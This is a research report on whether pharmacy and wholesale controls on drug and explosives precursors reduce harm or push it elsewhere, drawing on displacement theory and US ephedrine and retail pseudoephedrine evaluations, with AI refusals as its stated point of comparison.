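# Does refusing access reduce harm or displace it? Evidence from drug and explosives precursor controls, and what it implies for AI refusals

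## How refusing a sale can reduce harm or move it elsewhere

A pharmacist who refuses to sell a customer more cold tablets than the law allows is enforcing a precursor control. The tablets contain pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that illicit producers can turn into methamphetamine, and many governments limit how much of it one person may buy. Similar rules cover some fertilisers and other chemicals that bomb-makers have used. All of these rules rely on the fact that drug and bomb makers need materials, many of which first pass through lawful businesses that can refuse to sell them.

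The effect of refusing to sell someone cold tablets depends on what happens next. Many of these customers have a cold and go home with a smaller box or a weaker remedy. Someone who wanted the tablets to make methamphetamine may give up, or may only have to wait a few weeks until another purchase falls within the limit. They may also find a less careful shop nearby, use a different starting chemical, or buy from a supplier who never dealt with pharmacies. The attempt may also lead to detection, if the pharmacist's record of it reaches the police and they act on it. Counting refused sales doesn't show which of these outcomes occurred.

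The pharmacist is a *gatekeeper*, meaning a person, firm or system that can refuse access to something a would-be offender needs. So is a chemical wholesaler, or an AI model that declines to answer a question about explosives. A *point-of-access refusal* is a refusal made at the moment someone asks, at a counter or in a chat.

A *precursor* is a chemical used to make a drug or an explosive. Drug researchers often use the word only for chemicals that become part of the drug itself, but here it also includes solvents and reagents. A *wholesale control* is a rule on manufacturers, importers or bulk traders of precursors, and a *retail control* is a rule on sales to individual buyers. Both apply where lawful and unlawful trade meet. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a Czech time-series study, reports that the International Narcotics Control Board,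 which monitors the UN drug treaties, considers control at this point among the most valuable tools for cutting supply. The study adds that control is difficult because the pharmaceutical industry uses ephedrine and pseudoephedrine so widely that they are cheap and easy to find.

### Displacement and its opposite

*Displacement* is the move of a blocked activity to another source, place, time, method or target. *Diffusion of benefits* is the reverse, where a control also reduces harm that it did not aim at. The criminologist Thomas Reppetto sorted displacement into five kinds in 1976. Windle and Farrell (2012), in *Popping the Balloon Effect*, stretched the list to ten for drug enforcement and gave each kind a matching form of diffusion. Eight of the ten, applied to precursors, look like this:

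| Kind | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Buyers use another shop; traffickers ship through another port | Shipments through other ports fall too, because traffickers do not know which ports track cargo |
| Temporal | Buyers wait until the limit resets | Buying also falls at times when nobody is checking |
| Target | Buyers approach a different type of supplier | Buyers leave similar suppliers alone as well |
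| Tactical | Producers change their method or starting chemical | Producers make less when they have to change method |
| Crime-switch | Dealers sell a different drug | Dealers sell less of their other drugs too |
| Anticipatory | Buyers stock up before the rule starts | Buyers stop early, on hearing that the rule is coming |
| Offender | Somebody else supplies the same users | Others decide against entering the trade |
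| Market price | Scarcity raises prices and draws in new suppliers | The smaller, riskier market puts suppliers off |

Retail limits invite a tactic of their own, *smurfing*, in which several buyers, each within the legal limit, collect a large amount between them.

Offender and price displacement are easy to overlook because they can happen without the refused buyer doing anything. A small producer may give up for good after a refusal, but their customers may still find another dealer within the week. A researcher who interviewed only the producer would probably conclude that the refusal had worked completely.

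Displacement can also make matters better or worse. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American clearing house for police research, calls displacement "malign" when it makes matters worse, for instance through a shift to more serious offences or more vulnerable victims. Benign displacement is a shift to less harmful forms. Windle and Farrell argue that the authorities should use displacement deliberately, because traffickers forced off a preferred route lose time and have to find new contacts and methods. That seems right up to a point, but the argument is weaker where the new method turns out to be better than the old one, which the trafficker had kept only out of habit.

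Clarke and Weisburd gave the idea of diffusion its present form in 1994 in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, which grouped scattered reports of "halo" and "free rider" effects under one name. They proposed two mechanisms. In *deterrence*, offenders overestimate the risk of arrest. For example, a bus company in the north of England fitted live cameras to two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras to three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. In *discouragement*, the risk of arrest stays the same but the crime no longer seems worth the effort. On one British housing estate, officials replaced coin-fed gas and electricity meters only in homes that had already been burgled. Burglary fell across the estate, apparently because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

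A precursor rule could reduce harm or move it elsewhere. A buyer who knows that some pharmacies share their records, but not which ones, may avoid them all.

### Why a refused offender might stop

For a long time criminologists mostly assumed that displacement was inevitable. Clarke and Weisburd trace this assumption to theories that attribute crime to the offender's disposition. If the drive to offend is fixed, a locked door changes only where the crime happens. According to the rival rational choice perspective, displacement depends on whether some alternative offers roughly the same benefit without much more risk or effort.

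Two cases that Clarke and Weisburd cite are useful because they don't involve policing. When Germany began to require motorcyclists to wear helmets, motorcycle theft fell, because people who steal on impulse seldom carry a helmet. Thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise enough to offset the drop. When suppliers in England and Wales removed the poisonous component from household gas, suicides by gas ended without any substantial shift to other methods. Clarke and Weisburd attribute this to the lack of an equivalent substitute. It seems that even people with a very strong motive do not always look for another method.

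Both examples concern acts that people often commit alone and with little planning, unlike running a business. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide, displacement is more likely when the offender has an addiction, offends as a career, wants money rather than emotional release, or already knows other places and techniques. Someone who makes methamphetamine to use and to sell may meet all of these conditions, while a teenager who has watched a video about homemade explosives may meet none.

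### What the reviews of crime prevention found

In the best-known review, the criminologists Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of side effect, making 572 examinations in total. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, 26 percent of these examinations found displacement and 27 percent found diffusion. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a full comparison, spatial displacement was on average smaller than the original gain. Older reviews had similar results. Eck, for example, found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies.

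Later studies of policing are larger and more rigorous. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies in which police concentrated on the street corners or blocks with the most crime. Of 40 tests that measured effects in the surrounding area, 29 leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. Only one of those 11, a foot-patrol experiment in Philadelphia, was statistically significant, and even there the patrols prevented more crime than they displaced. *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* covers 43 studies of wider areas and also concludes that displacement is uncommon.

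Some evidence points to more displacement. In Bogotá, researchers randomly assigned 1,919 street segments to receive more policing or not. Braga and colleagues report that the property crime displaced to nearby streets exceeded the reduction on the targeted ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives a higher rate of displacement than Guerette and Bowers do. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 found some, and 30 of the 33 that looked for diffusion found it. These rates count whole studies, so a study that ran several tests counts as finding displacement even if only one test showed it. The rate for diffusion is probably so high partly because some researchers measured it when they already had reason to expect it.

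In one of CREST's cases, tighter security at the port of Rotterdam made it worthwhile for cocaine traffickers to bribe the employees who controlled access. Port employees then became involved in the trafficking, bypassing checks or passing on information and access cards.

These numbers carry over to chemicals less far than people often suppose, for two reasons. First, the 26 percent figure means that about a quarter of the examinations found some displacement, not that a quarter of blocked crimes moved elsewhere, so it should not be used in calculations as a rate of displacement. Second, nearly half of Guerette and Bowers's 572 examinations concerned displacement to nearby places, and only 9 percent concerned a change of tactics, which is the kind of displacement that a chemical control is most likely to provoke. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease on the limit of all such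 research, which is that if some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, even total displacement would be hidden by the normal variation in crime rates.

Research on the drug trade itself is less encouraging. Dandurand (2021), in *Law Enforcement Strategies to Disrupt Illicit Drug Markets*, reviewed efforts to interrupt supply and arrest sellers, and concluded that they tend to have very limited effects on availability and none that seem to last. Friesendorf (2005), in *Squeezing the Balloon*, studied an American-backed programme that tried to stop drug flights in South America from the late 1980s to 2001. The programme helped shift coca growing from Peru to Colombia and spread trafficking to new routes. An evaluation that covered only the surrounding two blocks would miss displacement over such distances.

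Windle and Farrell object to the "balloon" image, in which a squeeze in one place always produces an equal bulge in another. They suggest that enforcement contains a trade that growing commerce and better farming would otherwise have made much larger. They may well be right, but they concede that nobody can know how large the trade would have been without enforcement, so their argument could be used to excuse almost any result. Studies of enforcement therefore need a good comparison group.

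### A simple account of the balance

The following accounting model is this report's own. It contains no data and only keeps the quantities apart. Suppose that offenders make A attempts to obtain a chemical, and that each attempt, if it leads to the finished drug or bomb, causes harm H. Gatekeepers refuse a share r of the attempts. Of those refused, a share s succeed elsewhere, with k times the original harm. Then

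Remaining harm = A·H·[(1 − r) + r·s·k]

Suppose gatekeepers refuse 60 of 100 attempts (r = 0.6) and the other 40 go through. If 80 percent of the refused buyers succeed elsewhere (s = 0.8) and do the same harm as before (k = 1), they add 48, for a total of 88. Refusing 60 percent of attempts has then reduced harm by only 12 percent. If the substitute is 30 percent more harmful (k = 1.3), the 48 displaced attempts do as much harm as 62.4 of the original ones. The total is then 102.4, so the control has raised harm by 2.4 percent.

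The proportional change in harm is −r·(1 − s·k), so the control reduces harm when s·k is below 1 and increases it when s·k is above 1. With s at 0.8, the break-even value of k is 1.25. The refusal rate r affects the size of the change but not its direction, so when s·k is above 1, refusing more buyers increases harm further. If only 30 percent of refused buyers found another source, the same worse substitute would still leave harm about 37 percent lower.

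In practice the quantities are not independent. When every shop in a country applies the same rule, buyers have fewer places left to try, so s should fall. It should then rise over time as producers learn, so a study that stops after six months may measure s at its lowest. Diffusion lowers A. If news of the rule puts off a tenth of would-be buyers before they reach a counter, the 102.4 in the bad case becomes about 92, and the control reduces harm even in that case.

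Two further items belong in the account. Lawful buyers pay in time, in privacy and sometimes in worse treatment. Against that, a refusal or a suspicious purchase can produce a lead, often through a *suspicious-transaction report*, a seller's report to the authorities about a worrying purchase or attempted purchase. If N lawful purchases each bear a cost c, and a share q of refused attempts leads to a detection worth V, then

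Net benefit = A·H·r·(1 − s·k) + A·r·q·V − N·c

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 attempts that would each cause $10,000 of harm, and a million lawful purchases that each take $2 worth of extra time. With r = 0.6, s = 0.8 and k = 1, the control prevents $1.2 million of harm but costs lawful buyers $2 million, so prevention alone doesn't justify it. If one refusal in 20 leads to a detection worth $30,000, that adds $0.9 million, and the benefits slightly exceed the costs. The value of detection could therefore determine whether the control is worthwhile, but it is usually the least well-measured term. Refusal also reduces detection to some degree, since a buyer who moves to an unregulated source disappears from the records.

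### How researchers estimate the effect

Nobody can randomise a national law, so evaluators of precursor controls mostly rely on three designs.

An *interrupted time series* tests whether an outcome departs from its earlier trend when a rule takes effect. If hospital admissions for methamphetamine had been rising by five a month and then started to fall in the month of the new rule, the rule may have caused the fall, but so may anything else that happened that month. Stockpiling is a particular problem here because people buy more before the start date and less after it, and that drop can make the rule look successful.

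*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in places that adopted a rule with the change in places that had not. This removes trends that both groups share, but it assumes that the rule did not affect the comparison places. Displacement violates that assumption. Suppose police find 100 laboratories a year in each of two neighbouring states. One state adopts a rule and its count drops to 70, while ten producers cross the border and raise the other's count to 110. Subtracting one change from the other gives a fall of 40, but the true fall across both states is 20. Diffusion causes the method to understate the effect instead. Clarke and Weisburd mention an evaluation of cameras in London Underground stations in which theft and robbery also fell at nearby stations without cameras. The evaluators treated this as a coincidence that complicated their comparison, but it may have been part of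 the cameras' effect.

A *synthetic control* is a weighted mix of untreated places, built to match the treated place before the rule took effect. For example, no single state may resemble Oregon, but a mix of several others might have followed nearly the same path for the ten years before the rule. If Oregon and the mix diverge only after the rule, the gap between them is the estimate of the rule's effect. The method works well when only one place adopts a rule, but it cannot separate the rule's effect from that of another policy that began in the same place at the same time. Neighbours that absorb displaced trade are also poor choices for the mix, because the rule affects them too.

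### From laboratories to deaths

The choice of outcome matters as much as the study design. Controls on drug precursors can affect, in rough order, the number of laboratories that police find, the drug's price and purity, how many people use it and how much, and finally injury and death. People mostly care about injury and death, but evaluators often measure laboratories, because police forces count them and those counts change quickly after a control.

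A control can reduce the number of laboratories police find without measurably reducing drug supply or harm. Police find more laboratories when they search harder, so the count partly reflects their effort. The laboratories that close may also have been small. If home producers make a fifth of the methamphetamine consumed in a place, and a retail control halves their output, total supply falls by a tenth. If importers then replace three-quarters of that loss, a report that home production had halved would still be correct, but total supply would be only 2.5 percent lower, too small a change for most studies to detect in prices, let alone in deaths.

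Enforcement can increase while a drug becomes cheaper. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, quotes press coverage of figures from the EU's drugs agency showing that street prices of cocaine in Europe fell by an average of 18 percent between 2014 and 2024, while the product became 44 percent purer. This implies that a given amount of pure cocaine became roughly 43 percent cheaper while the authorities stepped up interceptions at major ports.

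Reducing the number of home laboratories reduces harm even if nobody stops using the drug, because these laboratories burn, explode and leave toxic residue in places where children live. Overdose deaths do not capture this benefit, so it needs its own measure, such as burns or contaminated homes. Overdose deaths also depend on which other drugs people take and how soon help arrives, so a change in deaths may not be due to the controls. Deaths are even harder to use as evidence for explosives controls, because bomb attacks are so rare in most countries that a single one can reverse a decade's trend. Purchases, thefts and seizures of chemicals are almost the only data series long enough to analyse.

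## US controls on bulk ephedrine, 1989 to 1997

Between 1989 and 1997 the US government introduced four rules on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, most of them wholesale controls. They make a good first test because researchers measured price, purity, arrests, treatment and hospital admissions as well as the number of laboratories, so we can see how far the effects reached and how long they lasted.

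### Why ephedrine was a promising control point

Methamphetamine producers in this period depended on ephedrine or its close relative pseudoephedrine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) point out in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that both require a complex, large-scale industrial process, so few firms produce them. *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, published in Correctional News, summarised a Portland Oregonian investigation that counted only nine factories worldwide. Nine factories and their customers are much easier to monitor than all the land where coca might grow.

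The largest traffickers also bought amounts that were hard to hide. In 1994, American customs officers at Dallas/Fort Worth airport seized two shipments of ephedrine, 5.7 tonnes in all, bound for fictitious Mexican firms. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) described the case in *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*. Investigators linked these shipments and a Dutch seizure to more than 70 tonnes of chemicals from the Czech Republic, which three Swiss firms had brokered.

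Suppliers inside the United States were often tablet makers and mail-order firms that knowingly sold to traffickers, which the DEA calls "rogue" companies. One bought about 191 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from January 1994 through May 1995. The DEA concluded that most of it became tablets for methamphetamine producers.

### Four rules and the products they left out

The first rule, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, took effect in August 1989. It required traders to keep records of bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine and to report imports and exports to the authorities. Companies that sold cold and asthma remedies lobbied hard, and Congress exempted over-the-counter tablets and capsules. Within a month of the law's passage, officers found ephedrine tablets in an American methamphetamine laboratory for the first time.

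The DEA's official history, *U.S. Chemical Control*, reports that the law still had an early effect. Over three years, the number of laboratories the agency seized fell by 61 percent, and reported injuries from illicitly made drugs fell by almost 60 percent. The drop in laboratories either did not last or did not extend to California, the centre of the trade. The Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* reports that state agents there raided 431 laboratories in the 1994–95 fiscal year, up from 285 five years earlier.

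Congress closed the first gap with the Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993. The act ended the exemption for tablets whose only active ingredient was ephedrine, and it required manufacturers, importers, exporters and distributors of the main precursors to register with the DEA. Record-keeping for ephedrine tablets began in April 1994, according to the DEA's *Combination Ephedrine And Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized*. The DEA's *Implementation of the Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993* gives 21 August 1995 as the date the detailed regulations took effect. Researchers who write about "the 1995 rule" mean these regulations.

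Producers switched again, this time to pseudoephedrine tablets and remedies that combine ephedrine with another drug. Between August 1994 and June 1995, one family with three shops in southern California sold about 37 tonnes of pseudoephedrine tablets to methamphetamine dealers. A federal prosecutor told the Los Angeles Times that this was roughly 100 times what drug manufacturers had sold to the region's hospitals and pharmacies. The makers of these pills did not have to record who bought them.

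The Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996 then extended controls to ephedrine combination products from October 1996 and to pseudoephedrine products from October 1997, with an exception for small consumer packs that later retail limits narrowed. Producers' switching from one product to the next is tactical displacement. It took little ingenuity, because each law exempted a product to spare people with colds or asthma, and producers could tell from the exemption what to buy next.

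### The collapse of 1995

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied the largest of these disruptions. In mid-1995, a government effort to cut off precursors disrupted the methamphetamine market while use was rising. The two economists used Californian data in what is essentially an interrupted time series, and also tracked how long each outcome took to recover.

The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55 percent. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests took longer, but were close to their earlier levels within 18 months.

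The total benefit was smaller than a peak fall of 50 percent suggests. If admissions dropped by half at once and then recovered in a straight line over 18 months, the number avoided would equal four and a half months of ordinary admissions. That is a substantial gain for a measure that put few people in prison, though much smaller than the gain from a permanent halving.

Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of substantial reductions in property or violent crime, even though methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by more than half. The drug may cause less crime than police tend to assume, or some users may have stolen less while others stole more to pay the higher price. *Precursor to crime*, a thesis on the same shortages, notes that the finding comes from California alone.

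Dobkin and Nicosia thought this might be the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major drug. In a conclusion that Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, they attributed it to the concentrated market for the ingredients and doubted that it would be easy to repeat with cocaine or heroin. In a later paper with Weinberg, they caution that the estimates rely largely on changes over time, with no unaffected comparison group, and so provide little evidence of how long such effects last if the market changes for other reasons. They add that a milder shortage may work differently from a severe one, because the users who respond to it may be the least addicted.

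### What the time-series studies add

James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu examined all four rules using ARIMA intervention analysis, another form of interrupted time series. It models how each month's figure depends on earlier months, the season and any long-term trend, then estimates how much the average level shifts when a rule takes effect. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews twelve such studies by Cunningham and his collaborators. Nearly all of them run the same test on a comparison series, usually another drug that the rule should not affect, but the first, a 2003 study of hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada, does not.

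In an editorial on that study, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, the drug policy researchers Reuter and Caulkins (2003) compared its results with other indicators. The table below takes the hospital, emergency and death figures from the editorial and most of the rest from Giommoni's review.

| | 1989 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products newly covered | Bulk powder | Ephedrine-only tablets | Ephedrine combinations | Pseudoephedrine products |
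| Hospital admissions, three states | −35% (California only) | −48% to −71% | No effect | −38% to −61% |
| Methamphetamine arrests, California | −44% | −51% | No effect | −60% |
| Purity, percentage points | −17 | −68 | No effect | −29 |
| Voluntary treatment admissions, California | – | −39% | – | −31% |
| Emergency department mentions of methamphetamine, national | −40% | −31% | – | −33% |
| Emergency department mentions of other drugs, national | −25% | +6% | – | +4% |
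| Methamphetamine-related deaths, six cities | +9% | −4% | – | −23% |

The two research teams report similar declines for 1995. Purity fell by 70 points in Dobkin and Nicosia's series and by 68 in Cunningham's. Treatment admissions fell by 35 percent in one study and 39 percent in the other.

The 1996 rule had no measurable benefit. It covered products that small producers used, while the large laboratories relied on other forms. Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan found the same pattern in *Impact of US and Canadian precursor regulation on methamphetamine purity* (2009). Rules aimed at large producers preceded big falls in purity, while rules aimed at small ones made little or no difference. The 1996 result also gives some reassurance about the method, because if the model tended to show a drop whenever a law started, it would probably have shown one then.

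Users do not seem to have switched to other drugs in large numbers. Cunningham and Liu's *Impact of methamphetamine precursor chemical legislation* (2008) examined demand for treatment after the 1995 and 1997 rules. According to Giommoni, methamphetamine treatment admissions in California fell by about a third after each rule, while admissions for heroin, cocaine and alcohol did not change. Someone who switches drugs may not need treatment for years, so this evidence covers only early and serious cases of crime-switch or drug-switch displacement.

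The way people took the drug changed too. *Methamphetamine suppression and route of administration*, by Cunningham, Liu and Muramoto, covers Californians in treatment. After the 1995 rule, the number who snorted methamphetamine fell by 50 percent and the number who smoked it by 43 percent, but the number who injected it fell by only 26 percent. If injectors tend to be the heaviest users, the shortage helped least the people at most risk. Giommoni sees a longer-run benefit, because Mexican methamphetamine replaced some of the domestic supply and its users more often smoke than inject. Smoking did rise by 40 percent after the October 1996 rule, but it seems unlikely that the rule caused this, since it had no other visible effect.

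In the purity study, the purity of American methamphetamine rose by 13 to 15 points after Canada introduced two precursor rules in 2003, then fell by 13 points after a 2004 Canadian rule on solvents and acids. The researchers suggest that the 2003 rules removed weaker producers and left stronger methamphetamine on the market. In Canada, hospital admissions rose by about 20 percent after the second and third rules. Giommoni finds it hard to explain why three similar rules within a year had such different effects, and the researchers' explanation looks as if it came after they saw the results. The model may also sometimes attribute a change to a rule when the change would have happened anyway. This is much less of a worry for the 1995 break, which is very large and appears in many separate series.

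### The 1995 rule or the supplier closures?

Besides issuing the August regulations, the government also acted directly against suppliers in 1995. From May to December, the DEA seized more than 25 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from three large rogue companies. Cunningham and Liu measure the same collapse as Dobkin and Nicosia, but they date the intervention to the regulations, while Dobkin and Nicosia write more broadly of a government effort against precursor suppliers.

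Dates alone cannot settle whether the seizures or the regulations mattered more. A decline that began in June would point to the seizures, and one that began in September would point to the regulations. But producers hold stocks, which delay any effect, and a dishonest firm that expects trouble with registration may close early. The time-series model also takes August as its starting point, so it would show a lower level after August even if admissions had begun to fall in June and stayed low.

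The August regulations did not restrict pseudoephedrine tablets, and many producers had already switched to them, so tighter rules on ephedrine alone should have caused only a fairly mild shortage. The seizures, however, took pseudoephedrine as well. The DEA also seized the records of the firm that court documents describe as the main supplier of pseudoephedrine tablets to the Riverside area. Record-keeping rules for ephedrine tablets had been in force for more than a year before the collapse, and methamphetamine use had kept rising.

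The seized stock of 25 tonnes cannot have caused an 18-month disruption by itself. The company that bought 191 tonnes in 17 months was buying about 11 tonnes a month, so the seized stock equalled little more than two months of one firm's purchases. The disruption presumably came from the loss of the suppliers.

India and the Czech Republic also tightened their export controls around this time, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the US measures. The Office of Justice Programs' *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990s* (1996) lists foreign cooperation and the closure of rogue companies as parts of a single campaign. The evidence is too tangled for a firm conclusion, but the closures probably accounted for most of the effect in 1995, and registration probably made it harder for new suppliers to take over.

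The DEA's closures removed rogue companies that willingly sold to traffickers, which is different from an honest seller declining a sale. This limits what the episode can teach about refusal. The closest thing to a refusal in the DEA's account is 11 shipments, totaling 15.5 tonnes, that legitimate chemical firms voluntarily helped the agency keep from rogue companies. Nobody has estimated how stopping those shipments alone would have affected the market.

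### The editorial's objections

Reuter and Caulkins accepted that precursor rules can affect the market, but they doubted that hospital admissions were enough to prove it. They reasoned that the rules did nothing to make a dose of methamphetamine safer, so a fall in admissions had to mean that people were using less, and other indicators of use should have fallen too. The purity studies, which appeared later, weaken the premise that the rules did not make doses safer. A gram that is 20 percent pure may well do less damage than one that is 90 percent pure, even if the same people buy it.

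Their objection is strong for 1989. That August, traffickers murdered Colombia's leading presidential candidate, and the Colombian and American governments responded by cracking down on cocaine. Emergency department mentions of cocaine, heroin and marijuana all fell by about a third. Much of the 35 percent fall in Californian methamphetamine admissions may therefore have had a cause other than the 1989 law. Marijuana is a better comparison than cocaine or heroin, because the law also covered chemicals used to make those two drugs but nothing used to grow marijuana.

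Studies of the 1995 shortage disagree mainly about price. Reuter and Caulkins used a quarterly federal series that showed no increase that year, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia later found that the price had tripled. Quarterly averaging cannot explain the difference, because even if the price tripled at once and then fell steadily back to normal over four months, at least one quarter would have averaged about two-thirds above normal. In *Parental Substance Use and Foster Care*, Cunningham and Finlay (2012; Scott Cunningham, not James) used the 1995 and 1997 shortages to show that parents' methamphetamine use increases admissions to foster care. According to Medical Xpress (2012), they also found a dramatic six-month price spike in 1995 and a smaller rise in 1997 that lasted about a year. Two later studies therefore contradict the flat federal series, which looks like the weaker evidence.

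The size of the fall in use is less certain. Cunningham and Finlay estimate that the restrictions reduced methamphetamine use by 4.1 percent, using self-referred treatment admissions among white users as a proxy. Dobkin and Nicosia report a much larger fall of 35 percent in treatment admissions. Their figure is a peak in California, which may explain part of the difference, but the gap is still a good reason not to apply that figure to the whole country.

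Tests of arrestees support a real decline in 1995. In San Diego, the share of male arrestees who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 42 percent in the first half of the year to around 35 percent in the second, according to Santa Cruz County (1998). The editorial's annual figures show a further fall to 29 percent in 1996. Four other western cities also had a substantial downturn. National treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell from 48,000 to 41,000 in 1996 before rising again.

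The evidence on the 1997 rule is mixed. Among the same five cities, only San Diego had a decline in positive tests, and national treatment admissions did not fall in 1998. Prices in the federal series rose by barely 10 percent, and only for a single quarter. But emergency mentions of methamphetamine fell by a third while those of other drugs rose slightly, and deaths in six cities fell by 23 percent. The rule probably did reduce harm, but by less than the hospital study implies. Because it came nearly two years after the big supplier seizures, a clearer record would have made it the best evidence that a rule can work without them.

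Cunningham and Liu do not seem to have replied directly to the editorial, but their later studies of arrests, treatment and purity answer part of the objection. These studies add the missing indicators and compare methamphetamine with other drugs, and the results for 1995 hold up well. Giommoni criticizes the team's findings on Canada, Mexico and cocaine but considers its results for the American rules of the 1990s convincing.

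The objection about costs has held up better. Reuter and Caulkins pointed out that the hospital study estimated the peak size of the effect, not its total over time, and that the study itself found the effects had almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months. Companies must register and keep records for as long as the law lasts, and patients may have fewer remedies to choose from. On the straight-line assumption above, ten years of compliance with the 1995 rule would have prevented four and a half months' worth of admissions. A defender of the rules could answer that each one produced a new shortage, and that repealing them would give methamphetamine producers their easiest source again. Whether that justifies the expense depends on figures that nobody had in 2003, and Giommoni was still asking for research on the costs to lawful industry in 2024.

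## US and Australian pharmacy limits, logbooks and purchase tracking

The rules of the 1990s barely restricted cold tablets sold in small consumer packs. In 2000, the Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act lowered the limits on retail sales but kept the exemption for blister packs, so a small producer could still buy the main ingredient at a supermarket. State governments began to close this gap in January 2004 with controls at the point of sale.

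### What changed at the counter

Thirty-five states adopted retail controls before the federal government did. According to Dobkin and colleagues, all 35 limited how much a customer could buy and required shops to keep the tablets locked up, behind the counter or under watch. Thirty also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of purchasers. Locked storage was meant to prevent theft, and the logbook to stop people from getting round the limit with repeated purchases. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act imposed sales limits nationwide in April 2006 and added identification, secure storage and logbook requirements that September.

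Unlike the wholesale controls, these rules burden ordinary people with a blocked nose. Pfizer responded with a version of Sudafed that used phenylephrine, a different decongestant sold without restriction. Reason's *War on Drugs*, from a libertarian magazine that opposes such laws, describes the substitutes as seemingly "completely ineffective". If that is right, many customers avoided the logbook and got no relief. Dobkin and colleagues noted that nobody had yet fully measured the burden on lawful buyers and shops.

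### Fewer laboratories, with no visible change in use

Because the states acted in different months, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could run a difference-in-differences study. It covers the period from January 2002 to as late as March 2008, month by month, and its basic model is

Y(s,t) = β·Law(s,t) + α(s) + γ(t) + error

Y is an outcome in state s and month t, such as the number of laboratories that police found. Law is 0 before the state's first restriction and 1 afterwards. α(s) removes lasting differences between states, and γ(t) removes nationwide changes in each month. β is then the effect of the law. Other versions of the model give each state its own trend and adjust for unemployment, food stamps and the weather.

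The national adjustment is important because the number of laboratories had already started to fall in early 2004, before most of the laws, and by 2007 it was less than half its earlier level. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of the laws.

Before the laws, police found about 14 laboratories per state per month. The laws reduced that by about five, or 36 percent. This is the cautious estimate, since the fall was around half in the other three versions of the model. Discoveries fell by 32 percent among the smallest laboratories, 54 percent in the next size up and 22 percent among the largest, though the last figure was not statistically significant. Weighting each group by how much it could produce, the researchers estimate that domestic capacity fell by about a quarter, or by 17 percent if the laws had no effect on the larger laboratories.

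The police counts probably understate the laws' effect. Some police departments visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks, which would have made the remaining laboratories easier to find. If the number of laboratories had halved while the chance of finding each one rose by a tenth, police would have recorded a fall of only 45 percent.

The other outcomes changed little. The table gives each estimate as a percentage of the outcome's level before the laws, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the 2013 draft.

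| Outcome | Level before the laws | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories found, per state per month | 13.9 | −36% | −56% to −16% |
| Price per gram | $49 | +4% | −7% to +16% |
| Purity | 57% pure | +8% | −1% to +17% |
| Positive workplace drug tests | 0.37% of tests | −3% | −12% to +7% |
| Hospital admissions with a positive test | 0.67% of admissions | +12% | −14% to +39% |
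| Arrests for possession | 8.4 per 10,000 people a year | −4% | −25% to +18% |
| Arrests for sale | 1.7 per 10,000 people a year | +1% | −9% to +11% |

(The arrest figures cover "dangerous non-narcotics", a police category that includes methamphetamine.)

These ranges rule out a fall like the one in 1995, when methamphetamine use among Californian arrestees dropped by more than half. The workplace tests make a fall in use of more than about 12 percent unlikely, and the hospital data make a fall of more than 14 percent unlikely. Possession arrests are much less informative, since they could have dropped by a quarter without the study detecting it.

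These ranges are wide enough to include a smaller benefit, which is all that anyone should have expected. The DEA estimated that laboratories below the largest class supplied about 35 percent of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004. If those laboratories lost a quarter of their output and nobody replaced any of it, total supply would have fallen by about 9 percent. We therefore cannot tell from the drug tests alone whether other suppliers replaced all of the lost output or none of it.

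Drug tests are also poor at detecting reduced use. A urine test usually detects methamphetamine taken in the previous three to five days, and halving intake shortens that window by only 9 to 12 hours, so heavy users who cut down would mostly have kept testing positive. The workplace data end in April 2006, too early to follow the late-adopting states for a full year.

Several large chains, including Walmart, Target and CVS, planned to apply the restrictions in all their stores around August 2005, whether or not the state had a law. Voluntary restrictions in the comparison states would make the laws look less effective than they were, so Dobkin and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 22 states that had acted before then. Laboratories fell by about 44 percent in those states, but price, purity, use and arrests still showed no significant change.

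*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a review of 26 studies by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), cites a bigger drop in laboratories, 65 percent, from a 2011 paper by McBride and colleagues. That figure combines a 48 percent fall from state policies with a further 33 percent fall from the federal purchase limits (0.52 × 0.67 leaves about 35 percent of the original number). The state figure alone is close to Dobkin and colleagues' higher estimates, so including the federal limits accounts for most of the gap. McBride's team also studied only the states that adopted rules before October 2005, over three years, which makes it harder to separate the laws' effect from the decline already under way.

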